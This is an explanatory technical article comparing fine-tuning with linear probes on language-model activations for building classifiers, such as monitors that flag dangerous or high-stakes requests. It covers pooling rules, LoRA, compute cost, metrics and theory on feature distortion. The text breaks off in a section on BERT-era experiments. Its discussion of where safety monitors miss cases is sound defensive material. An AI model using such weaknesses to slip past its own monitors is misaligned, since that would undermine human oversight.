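# Fine-Tuning a Language Model or Probing Its Residual Stream to Classify a Concept

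## What fine-tuned classifiers and probes are

A text classifier assigns a label to text, such as spam or not spam, praise or complaint, dangerous or harmless. Developers now often build classifiers out of large language models, which have already learned a great deal about language from their original training. The two main methods are fine-tuning and probing. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples, changing its weights (the numbers that determine its computation) until the model outputs the label. Probing trains a small separate classifier, the probe, on the vectors the model computes internally while processing the text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

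A concept here is the property to detect, and in practice a set of labelled examples defines it. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) calls an interaction high-stakes when the context indicates that a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. The positive examples include an angry complaint that negligence at a construction site endangers everyone there, and the negative examples include a plea to stop arguing about where to have dinner. The language model GPT-4o wrote and scored these examples, and the researchers acknowledge that a classifier trained on them may learn what GPT-4o labels high-stakes rather than a broader concept. Fine-tuning on the same labels would carry the same risk.

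An operator wants to know which classifier labels new requests most accurately within a reasonable budget. A researcher may want to know whether a particular model represents a request as dangerous during ordinary use. A fine-tuned model can label every request correctly without answering the researcher's question, since the fine-tuning may have created the distinction. A successful probe shows at least that the original model's internal vectors contain enough information for a simple rule to recover the label.

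### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as reading and adding. Each layer takes the current vector at a token position as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to that vector. The running total is the residual stream:

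residual stream after layer ℓ = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention takes information from one token's residual stream and adds it to another's. The MLP, a small neural network, works on each token's residual stream separately. In a model that generates text from left to right, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the vector at the last token can contain information from the whole text.

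Layers communicate only through the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds to it stays there unless another layer cancels it out, so it is a natural place to look for a concept. Elhage and colleagues also point out that it has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the vector space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. (This sets aside a rescaling step called layer normalization.) So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to represent danger, and more reason to look for a direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the coordinates. The vectors have hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.3-70B, the 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta that McKenzie and colleagues probed, has 80 layers and a residual stream with 8,192 coordinates. An activation is the value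 of an internal vector on a given text, here the residual stream at one layer and one token.

### The linear probe

A linear probe turns one activation h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has as many entries as h. The product w·h multiplies the two entry by entry and sums the results, so it measures how far the activation points in the direction w. The number b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. This model is called logistic regression. Training picks the w and b that minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

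Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image-recognition networks. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer without letting any of them influence the network, and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They describe inserting a probe as a way to test whether information about some factor is present in that part of the model. They also note that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it might when training a whole network.

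Researchers must choose which layer to probe, and their choices vary. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means testing candidate layers on held-out parts of the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer from the middle of Google's model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses one about 95% of the way up.

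Obeso and colleagues want a score for every token, because their probes flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing them. For a concept like dangerous requests the label belongs to the whole text, and the token scores have to be pooled into one. A toy case makes the differences between pooling rules visible. Suppose that activations have three coordinates, that the text is "explosives please", and that each word is one token. The numbers are invented:

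- probe: w = (1, −0.5, 2), b = −1
- "explosives": h = (1, 0, 1.5), so w·h + b = 1 + 0 + 3 − 1 = 3, and p = 0.95
- "please": h = (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), so w·h + b = 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and p = 0.31

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Probability for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | sigmoid(−0.8) | 0.31 |
| Mean | sigmoid((3 − 0.8) / 2) = sigmoid(1.1) | 0.75 |
| Maximum | sigmoid(3) | 0.95 |
| Exponential moving average | highest of 0.48 and 0.39 | 0.48 |
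| Attention-weighted | sigmoid(0.86 × 3 + 0.14 × (−0.8)) = sigmoid(2.46) | 0.92 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, three of these rules flag the text and two let it through, on the same w and b.

The moving average in the table follows *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. The average starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new token's probability, so it is 0.48 after "explosives" and 0.39 after "please". The final score is the highest value the average reaches. Because each token moves the average only halfway, it takes a run of alarming tokens to bring it close to 1. The attention-weighted rule uses a second trained vector, q, and weights each token in proportion to e^(q·h). With q = (0, −1, 1), the two tokens get weights of 0.86 and 0.14.

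The choice between the mean and the maximum starts to matter in long texts. Suppose a request of a thousand tokens contains ten that score 3, while the rest score −0.8. The mean falls to −0.76 and the probability to 0.32, because the harmless tokens outweigh the dangerous passage. The maximum still gives 0.95, but a harmless request of the same length has a thousand chances to cause a false alarm with one stray high score. Averaging over a short sliding window is a compromise. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the scores of neighbouring tokens during training so that a single spurious activation does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. They also consider a probe that takes in several layers at once, with the activations joined end to end into a longer h.

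In a variant of last-token pooling, the earlier Anthropic study appends a sentence asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, then applies the probe to that sentence's final token. This is meant to let attention gather the relevant information at that token, but the model must process some extra tokens.

### Full fine-tuning, partial fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning can use the same output formula. To turn a language model into a classifier, McKenzie and colleagues removed its final layer, which normally converts the residual stream into predictions of the next token, and attached a linear classification head in its place. They then trained everything. The head computes what a linear probe computes. The difference lies in what the training may adjust:

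- probe: choose w and b to minimize the loss, with the model's weights θ fixed at their original values
- full fine-tuning: choose w, b and θ together to minimize the loss

Fine-tuning changes h itself. Training can reshape the activations until the classes separate well, whereas a probe uses the activations as they are. A fine-tuned classifier also doesn't strictly need a head. Cunningham, Peng and their co-workers train theirs to continue the text with the word "harmful" or "not", so the model's ordinary next-token prediction provides the label.

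Fine-tuning a language model to classify text predates today's chatbots. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) took a pretrained recurrent language model, a design from before transformers became dominant, added two new layers on top, and fine-tuned it for tasks such as sorting film reviews. They also pooled the hidden states, joining the last, the maximum and the mean into one vector. They were mainly concerned about catastrophic forgetting, in which aggressive training on a small labelled set erases what the base model (the pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts) had learned. To prevent this, they used gradual unfreezing, which trains the last layer first, then the last two, and so on until all the layers are being trained.

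Partial fine-tuning trains only some of the layers, usually the last ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. The Anthropic cost study tested fine-tuning the last one, two, four, eight and sixteen layers of a large Claude model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, takes a different route to a smaller training job. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train a correction to it, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

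W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values for one matrix as r × (inputs + outputs). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries, or 128 times as many.

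In a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, full fine-tuning adjusts all 8 billion parameters, while LoRA at rank 16 on two such square matrices in each layer adjusts about 8.4 million. A linear probe on one layer adjusts 4,097. LoRA also reduces storage. Hu and colleagues report that using it at rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA does not reduce the computation needed to run the classifier. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and use the result as an ordinary model that runs at the same speed as the original.

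### Which weights, which model, which forward pass

Comparisons of "probes" with "fine-tuning" often mix up three separate choices. The first is which weights to train on the labels. The second is whether to build the classifier from the monitored model, meaning the deployed model whose inputs or outputs need checking, or from another, usually smaller, model. The third is whether the classifier shares the monitored model's forward pass, the single run through all its layers that the model already performs on the text.

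| Classifier | What the labels train | Model it is built on | Shares the forward pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | w and b | Monitored model | Yes |
| LoRA probe | w, b and LoRA matrices in the layers below | Monitored model | Yes, but alters it |
| Retrained last layers | Those layers | Monitored model | Up to the point where they branch off |
| Separate classifier | All weights, or LoRA matrices | Second model, usually smaller | No |
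| Prompted classifier | Nothing | Any model | Usually no |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* fine-tuned a typical separate classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to guard the larger Claude Opus 4. A prompted classifier is a language model that is given the text and a question about the label, without being trained on labels. Even when it is the same model as the monitored one, it generally has to run on the text a second time because the added instructions change the input.

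Retrained last layers can run as a side branch. The deployed model computes its lower layers once, then the original top layers write the answer while the retrained copies produce the label, so the chatbot's answers don't change. The LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues does change the model that writes the text, because it adds LoRA matrices to all the layers below the probe and trains them together with w and b. To limit this change, they add a second term to the loss that penalizes either drift from the original model's behaviour or poor next-token prediction. An ordinary probe doesn't need this term because it leaves the model unchanged.

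Many published comparisons vary all three choices at once, comparing a probe on a frozen 70-billion-parameter model with a fully trained 8-billion-parameter model. If the two perform equally well, the result helps an operator decide what to deploy, but it does not isolate the effect of freezing the weights, because the larger model's size may have made up for the performance lost by freezing them.

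### The cost of each token

The sharing of the forward pass accounts for nearly all of a probe's price advantage. A linear probe on a residual stream 8,192 wide performs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions for each token, some 16 thousand operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The ratio is close to a million. (McKenzie and colleagues, whose estimates these are, leave out a part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. At 4,000 tokens it would add about 7% to the classifier's bill.)

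The gap looks smaller when compared with the computation the monitored model already does. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 140 billion operations per token. The separate classifier adds 11% to that, retraining one layer out of 80 adds very roughly 1 to 2%, and the probe adds about one part in eight million.

All of this assumes that somebody is running the large model on that text anyway. If nobody is, as with an archive of old messages that no chatbot will ever answer, the operator has to run the 70-billion-parameter model just for the probe. Even if the run stops at layer 31, it takes about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the 8-billion-parameter classifier. An operator who uses a closed model through an interface that does not expose activations also needs extra computation, because they have to run a second model to get activations for the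 probe.

Operation counts also don't measure delay. According to Cunningham and colleagues in the cost study, a separate classifier can check a prompt in parallel with the monitored model without delaying it. When checking the model's output, the classifier lags at least one forward pass behind, while a probe produces its score as the model generates the text. An operator can also combine methods in a cascade, where a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes selected cases to one that uses more.

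### Measuring a classifier

Every classifier above produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous requests but also flags more of the harmless ones. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags.

Researchers usually use AUROC when they want one number that does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so a perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

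AUROC can hide the thing an operator cares about most. Suppose there are 100 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and compare two classifiers:

- Classifier A ranks 80 of the dangerous requests above every harmless one. It has no idea about the other 20, whose scores are scattered evenly among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.
- Classifier B ranks every dangerous request above 900 of the harmless ones, but below the remaining 100. Its AUROC is 0.9 as well.

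At a false positive rate of 1%, which is ten harmless requests, classifier A catches 80 of the 100 dangerous requests. Classifier B catches none, because its 100 highest scores all belong to harmless requests. At a false positive rate of just over 10%, B catches all 100 and A catches about 82. B is worthless as the last line of defence, but it would be the better of the two as the first stage of a cascade.

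The low end of the curve matters because dangerous requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms, against at most 100 correct ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore report recall at a 1% false positive rate alongside AUROC. The Anthropic cost study describes recall at any single rate as too noisy and instead computes the area over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that strict thresholds count as much as lax ones. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted error in which the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, and twenty-five times as much as the false alarm rate on harmless questions that look like attacks. Those weights reflect a judgement about what annoys users and what endangers them, and a company with different users could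 reasonably choose other weights, which could change which classifier is best.

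## What theory predicts about accuracy

Suppose a probe and a fine-tuned classifier both read the residual stream at layer L of the same model, with everything above L cut off. The probe is then the special case of fine-tuning in which the model's weights θ stay at their original values θ₀, so the best training loss that fine-tuning can reach is never higher than the probe's:

lowest loss over w, b and θ ≤ lowest loss over w and b, with θ = θ₀

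The left side searches everything the right side searches, and more. LoRA sits in between, because a LoRA probe whose matrix B stays at zero is an ordinary probe, and full fine-tuning can reproduce any correction BA. A classifier that keeps all the model's layers, with its head at the top, can match the probe too. Layers only add to the residual stream, so fine-tuning could set the output matrices of every layer above L to zero, and the head would receive the stream just as it left layer L. (This again leaves layer normalization aside.)

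A fine-tuning run may not reach the lowest possible training loss. But if it starts from the trained probe and takes small enough steps downhill, it can't end with a higher loss than the probe's. The argument does not apply when comparing a probe on a large model with a smaller fine-tuned model, where either could have the lower training loss.

The inequality doesn't guarantee anything about accuracy on new texts. A linear rule on 8,192 coordinates can fit any labelling of up to 8,193 texts, even random labels, unless the activations line up in some special way. With a small labelled set, both methods can therefore push the training loss close to zero, so comparing their training losses doesn't distinguish them. Many settings of the weights fit the training set equally well but classify other texts differently. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained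 Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, point out that fine-tuning a pretrained network and training the same network from scratch minimize the same loss and differ only in their starting weights, yet reach different accuracy on new data. A theory of accuracy therefore has to account for how the weights change during training from a given starting point.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

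Kumar and colleagues analyzed that path for a network with two linear layers, a feature extractor and a head. In the smallest version, which has two inputs and one feature, the true function is y = x₁ + x₂ and the network predicts v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). After pretraining, the feature is already correct, with b = (1, 1). The head v starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0), for which y = 1.

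Probing keeps b fixed and sets v = 1. On the new input (0, 1) it predicts 1, which is correct.

Fine-tuning moves v and b together. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes them at these rates, where r = v·b₁ − 1 is the current error on the training example:

- rate of change of v = −2r·b₁
- rate of change of b₁ = −2r·v
- rate of change of b₂ = 0

The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in the training data. The first two rates imply that v² − b₁² is constant, since its rate of change is 2v(−2r·b₁) − 2b₁(−2r·v) = 0. It starts at 0 − 1 = −1. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, and combining the two equations gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The network now fits the training example perfectly, but on (0, 1) it predicts v·b₂ = 0.786 instead of 1. Because b₁ grew, the network could fit the training example with the head v below 1, but b₂ didn't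 grow, so a correct prediction on (0, 1) requires v = 1.

A classifier can give the right label even when the size of its prediction is wrong. If the label is whether y is positive, a prediction of 0.786 still gives the right label. On the input (−0.9, 1), however, the probe correctly predicts 0.1, while the fine-tuned network predicts −0.9 + 0.786 = −0.114, which gives the wrong label.

The outcome depends on where the head starts and on how fast each part learns:

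| Training method | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction for (0, 1), truth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 0.786 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1.817 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at the probe's solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0, feature learns 100 times more slowly | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

The general result covers many inputs and many features, under these assumptions:

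- The truth is an exact linear function of k features, with no noise.
- The pretrained features are within a small distance ε of the right ones, up to rotation.
- The training inputs span only some of the directions in the input space. Kumar and colleagues give 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 spanned directions and 100 features as an illustration.
- The shifted test inputs vary in every direction, including those absent from the training data.
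- Training is gradient flow on the squared error, from a random or zero head.

Under these conditions the error E of the fine-tuned network on shifted inputs satisfies, at every moment of training,

√E ≥ √σ × [ (cos α / √k) × min(φ, φ² / ‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here w\* is the true weight vector on the inputs, and σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. α is the largest principal angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, and φ measures how misaligned the starting head is with the right one. If φ is zero, the bound is no longer positive and fine-tuning may do no harm. With perfect features, ε is zero, so the fine-tuned network always makes some error under shift, whereas a probe makes none. As the features approach perfection, the ratio of the probe's error to the fine-tuned network's goes to zero.

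A larger ε weakens the bound and eventually makes it negative, at which point it is uninformative. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred a bound that rises as the features get worse, but they could not rule out that errors from pretraining and fine-tuning cancel each other.

The same theory predicts that fine-tuning, though less accurate under a large shift, is more accurate in distribution, meaning on new data from the same source as the training data. If the pretrained features are slightly imperfect, no head can fit the data exactly, but fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does. Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning then has the lower error in distribution, provided that the training examples span all the directions in which data from that source vary.

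### When the argument fails

Fine-tuning does no damage in the small example if the training data cover the shift. With (0, 1) as a second training input, fine-tuning fits both inputs exactly and gets every other input right. If the pretrained feature is also poor, say b = (1, 0.2), the probe can't fit both inputs. Its best fit is v = 1.154, which predicts 1.15 on one input and 0.23 on the other, when both should be 1. Fine-tuning corrects the feature and fits both.

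Keeping the updates small also protects the feature, as the last row of the table shows. A penalty for moving b away from its pretrained value protects it too, because the loss and the penalty are then both zero only when v = 1 and b = (1, 1).

Operators of a classifier for dangerous requests probably have more control over coverage than over the other conditions. Training on requests in many languages and formats leaves fewer directions uncovered, but operators rarely know in advance which directions attackers will use.

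### The image experiments of 2022

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers, using ten datasets that measure accuracy under shift. In one task, the network learned animal categories from some species and was tested on others. For bears, the training images showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. Across the datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% in distribution and probing averaged 82.9%. Under shift, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and probing 66.2%. The gap was widest on DomainNet, where networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. Probing reached 79.7% there and fine-tuning 55.5%.

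Probing won on eight of the ten shifts. Fine-tuning won on CIFAR-10.1, by almost ten points, and on ImageNetV2. The theory predicts this because the makers of both datasets copied the way the original data was collected, so the shift is small. Fine-tuning also did better under shift, by 71% to 66%, when the researchers repeated the animal task with a weaker pretrained network, as the theory predicts.

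Training for too long does not fully explain why the fine-tuned networks did worse. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data itself, an advantage no operator has. Fine-tuning's accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% that probing reached with the same selection method.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. In the linear theory, features don't change in directions missing from the training data. In the real network, on the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but only by about 13%. A deep network uses the same weights for every image, so training on some images also moves the features of others, and the linear theory doesn't describe how this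 affects accuracy.

These are results on image networks from 2022, and the pretrained features of a current language model may be better or worse suited to a given concept. On text, *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares the two methods at detecting AI-written text from generators absent from the training data. A linear probe on a model that was never fine-tuned scored 0.752 and the fine-tuned detector scored 0.831, where chance is 0.5. The part of the detector's signal that fine-tuning had added scored only about 0.55 to 0.60 on new generators, against 0.72 to 0.86 for the part already present in the original model. This poor transfer resembles what the distortion theory predicts. But with the same training data, the fully fine-tuned classifier still beat the probe on four of five model architectures. A fine-tuned classifier can remain accurate on new kinds of data if it inherits a large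 signal from the original model, even if fine-tuning itself contributed little.

### Probing first, then fine-tuning

If the problem comes from the head's poor starting weights, the remedy is to train a probe, copy its w and b into the head, and only then fine-tune the whole network. In the small example, the error r is already zero when fine-tuning starts, so the weights don't change and the prediction for (0, 1) stays at 1. The extra step adds little computation because training a probe takes far less than fine-tuning. Howard and Ruder's gradual unfreezing is similar in that it also trains the top of the network before the layers below.

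In the image experiments, the two-step method averaged 85.7% accuracy in distribution and 68.9% under shift, beating either method alone in both cases. On the animal task, it moved the features of familiar images only about a seventeenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. Kumar and colleagues proved only that the method makes no error under shift when the pretrained features are perfect, in which case the probe alone makes no error either. They could not prove an upper limit on the error for imperfect features.

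### The kernel account for language models

A transformer is not a two-layer linear network, and Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, wanted an explanation that applies to one. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a network by a straight-line extrapolation from its starting weights. Under this approximation, training changes the score of any text x by a sum over the training texts. For a classifier with a single score, the formula is

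change in score(x) = η × Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] × δᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, and δᵢ is the label of training text i minus the probability the classifier currently gives it. P equals h(x)·h(xᵢ) + 1, so it is large when the two texts have similar activations. Training a probe changes scores only through P. F comes from the layers below the head and measures how similarly the two texts' activations respond to changes in those layers.

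The head's weights w appear twice in F but only once in the corresponding formula for the change in h. If w becomes ten times longer, a given movement of the activations changes the score ten times as much, so fine-tuning can correct the scores with a tenth of the movement. Training a probe first therefore reduces how far fine-tuning moves the activations in two ways: it makes the remaining errors δᵢ small, as Kumar and colleagues argued, and it makes w long.

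Cross-entropy loss makes w grow longer during probing. A positive example with a score of 3 has a loss of 0.049. Doubling w and b raises the score to 6 and reduces the loss to 0.0025, so training keeps lengthening w even after the predicted labels are correct. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the loss by adjusting the whole network, and w barely changes. Tomihari and Sato measured this in RoBERTa-base, a small language model by today's standards. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the length of the head's weights went from 0.78 to 31 during probing and stayed at 0.78 during ordinary fine-tuning. When they rescaled the head's weights before fine-tuning, greater lengths almost always led to smaller changes in the activations.

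A long w makes the probabilities overconfident. On RTE, the worst gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 64 percentage points after the two-step method and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing all the scores by one constant, fitted on held-out data, cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points. The division keeps the texts in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC, and an operator who sets the threshold by the false positive rate can skip this step.

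For a linear feature extractor and a single pass of training, Tomihari and Sato prove that LoRA's F is, with high probability, close to a constant multiple of full fine-tuning's F. The constant depends on the rank and the scale of the initial values. Freezing the original matrices, as LoRA does, thus doesn't protect the features by itself, although a small constant may. On RTE, activations moved an average distance of 10.6 under LoRA, and 4.6 when a probe was trained first.

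The approximation holds only while the weights stay near their starting point. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested it on 14 language tasks and found that it often holds when a prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word. This suggests it may also hold for classifiers that answer with a word, though it may not hold for long training runs on large labelled sets. Tomihari and Sato name the single pass of training as a limitation.

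### When pretraining has missed a feature

A kernel account also leaves out what may be the best reason to fine-tune, which is to learn a feature that the base model lacks. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study this case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. The target function is a sum of m + 1 nonlinear features. The pretrained network has m of them, plus a spare unit with tiny weights that point in a random direction. A probe cannot learn the missing feature, however many labels it gets.

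When the pretrained model lacks a feature that the task needs, probing before fine-tuning only delays the damage to the existing features. The best head gives those features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. As fine-tuning starts to learn the missing feature, the weights have to be corrected, and the existing features change along with them.

Boursier and Flammarion propose letting the head learn much faster than the layer below. They prove that, in the limit where the head refits instantly and the spare unit starts vanishingly small, the spare unit turns towards the missing feature while the others stay where they are. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles and that the number of input dimensions is large compared with m². They dropped the right-angle assumption in simulations with 20 known features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples. Fast head learning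 and a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights gave the lowest test error. Probing followed by fine-tuning did well at first, then deteriorated, and eventually distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Every method except probing reached almost zero training loss, so an operator could not have used training loss to choose among them.

Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite order on the animal task, where the two-step method beat both a faster head and an explicit penalty. The base model probably lacked nothing important for that task. The probe alone reached 96.5% in distribution, so its head was already close to right. If so, a probe's accuracy on familiar data helps indicate which method to use. If the probe is nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned model, starting from its head should be safe. If it is much less accurate, the base model may lack something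 the task needs, and slow or penalized updates to the lower layers look like the better choice. No one has proved this rule for transformers.

How readily a network refines its features during fine-tuning may also depend on the weights it had at the start of pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for the error after fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks, a simplified design in which each input has its own chain of weights. They find a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers reduces this trade-off, so that fine-tuning can both reuse the old features and narrow them down to the few that the new task needs. Image networks and small transformers trained on modular arithmetic showed a similar dependence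 on the starting weights. Two models on which probes do equally well could therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning, and someone who fine-tunes a finished model can no longer choose its starting weights.

### Information that a simple rule can use

A linear rule works on layer 31, although a linear rule on raw text usually does badly. The activations can't contain more information than the text, because the model computes them from the text alone. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can increase its mutual information with a label. Mutual information is how much an observer with unlimited computing power could reduce their uncertainty about the label by using the data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a model's representations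 hold the same information about a linguistic label as the original sentence, assuming that different sentences never produce identical vectors. They argue that the field needs a formal notion of how easily one can extract that information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had supplied a candidate. They fix a set V of classifiers that the observer may use, and define

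usable information = (lowest expected loss in V without seeing the input) − (lowest expected loss in V after seeing it)

with cross-entropy as the loss. If V is the set of linear probes, the usable information is how much the best probe improves on always giving the same probability. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. In that case, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes, no representation is more useful than another if one can convert each into the other without loss.

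Computation can create usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text hold the same information for an observer with unlimited computing power, but an ordinary reader can predict far more from the plain text. For a simpler example, suppose reviews contain four equally common phrases, "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", and two numbers describe each phrase. The first is 1 if the phrase contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad". The second is 1 without "not" and −1 with it. A phrase is praise exactly when the product of the two numbers is 1, so the numbers determine the label and carry one bit of information about it. Yet a linear probe can use none of that information, because the best one gives every phrase a probability of 0.5. If a layer computes the product and writes it to the residual stream, a linear probe can use the whole bit.

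Xu and colleagues prove a counterpart to the nesting argument in this framework, which is that enlarging V can never raise the lowest achievable loss. They also bound how far an estimate from a finite sample can be from the true usable information, and this bound gets looser as V becomes more able to fit random labels. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that a large V will do badly. It also doesn't cover a change in the data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that estimating usable information assumes the training and held-out data follow the same distribution.

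Usable information also explains how a probe on a large model could beat a smaller model fine-tuned on the same labels. The smaller model has access to all the information in the text, but its layers may be unable to compute what the larger model has already computed and represented in a form that a linear rule can use.

### When the label concerns the model

Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies only when the label depends on the text and not on the model processing it. Whether a word is a noun and whether a request is dangerous depend only on the text, but whether the model knows the answer to a question also depends on the model.

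Suppose one model has learned where a certain novelist was born and another hasn't. An observer receives a question about the birthplace but isn't told which model will answer, and each is equally likely. The question is the same in both cases, so its text carries no information about whether the model has learned the answer. The models' activations differ and could carry a full bit of information about this. The data-processing inequality still holds, but the input now includes the model's weights as well as the text, and a classifier that reads only the text doesn't receive the weights. A separate classifier can also lack information when it isn't given the monitored model's instructions or earlier messages.

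With a single fixed model and no hidden text, the text is again enough in principle, since it determines every activation. A text classifier could learn from labelled examples which questions the model can answer, but in practice it would have to learn this topic by topic, while a probe starts from the results of the model's own computation. A fine-tuned copy of the monitored model also starts with what that model has learned. A smaller model from another developer does not, and its disadvantage on such labels could be large, so tests on models' own states should be considered separately from tests on the content of text. Some concepts, such as the invented citations that Obeso and colleagues target, involve both a fact about the world (whether the cited article exists) and a fact about the model (whether it was guessing).

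Fine-tuning can also violate the nesting argument's assumption that the labels stay fixed as θ changes. A LoRA probe changes the monitored model, which after enough training may correctly answer questions it got wrong when the researchers labelled its answers, or fail on questions it used to get right. The old labels may then be wrong for the changed model. Fine-tuning a separate copy avoids this because the labels still describe the original, but each training step moves the copy's activations further from those of the model it is meant to monitor.

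## Experiments that train none, part or all of the same model

In a fair test of these predictions, every classifier starts from the same pretrained weights, trains on the same labelled examples and is scored on the same texts. Any difference in accuracy then comes from which weights training could change, not from the size or quality of the model.

Even when both methods use the same model, a poor choice of learning rate for either one, or of layer or pooling rule for the probe, looks like a weakness of the method. Results also vary by chance between training runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which comparisons based on one run per method missed three out of four real improvements.

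### From BERT to small language models

Devlin, Chang and colleagues made an early comparison in 2018, when they introduced BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. They used it to find the names of people, places and organizations in news articles. Fine-tuning all of BERT beat a classifier on its frozen activations by only about 0.3 points of F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct. A year later, *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, by Peters, Ruder and Smith, compared the two approaches on a wider range of tasks. Neither was better on every task, and which did better depended on how closely the task resembled the model's pretraining. In both studies the classifier on the frozen activations could be a sizeable neural network, so the results are weak evidence of how well a linear rule would have done.

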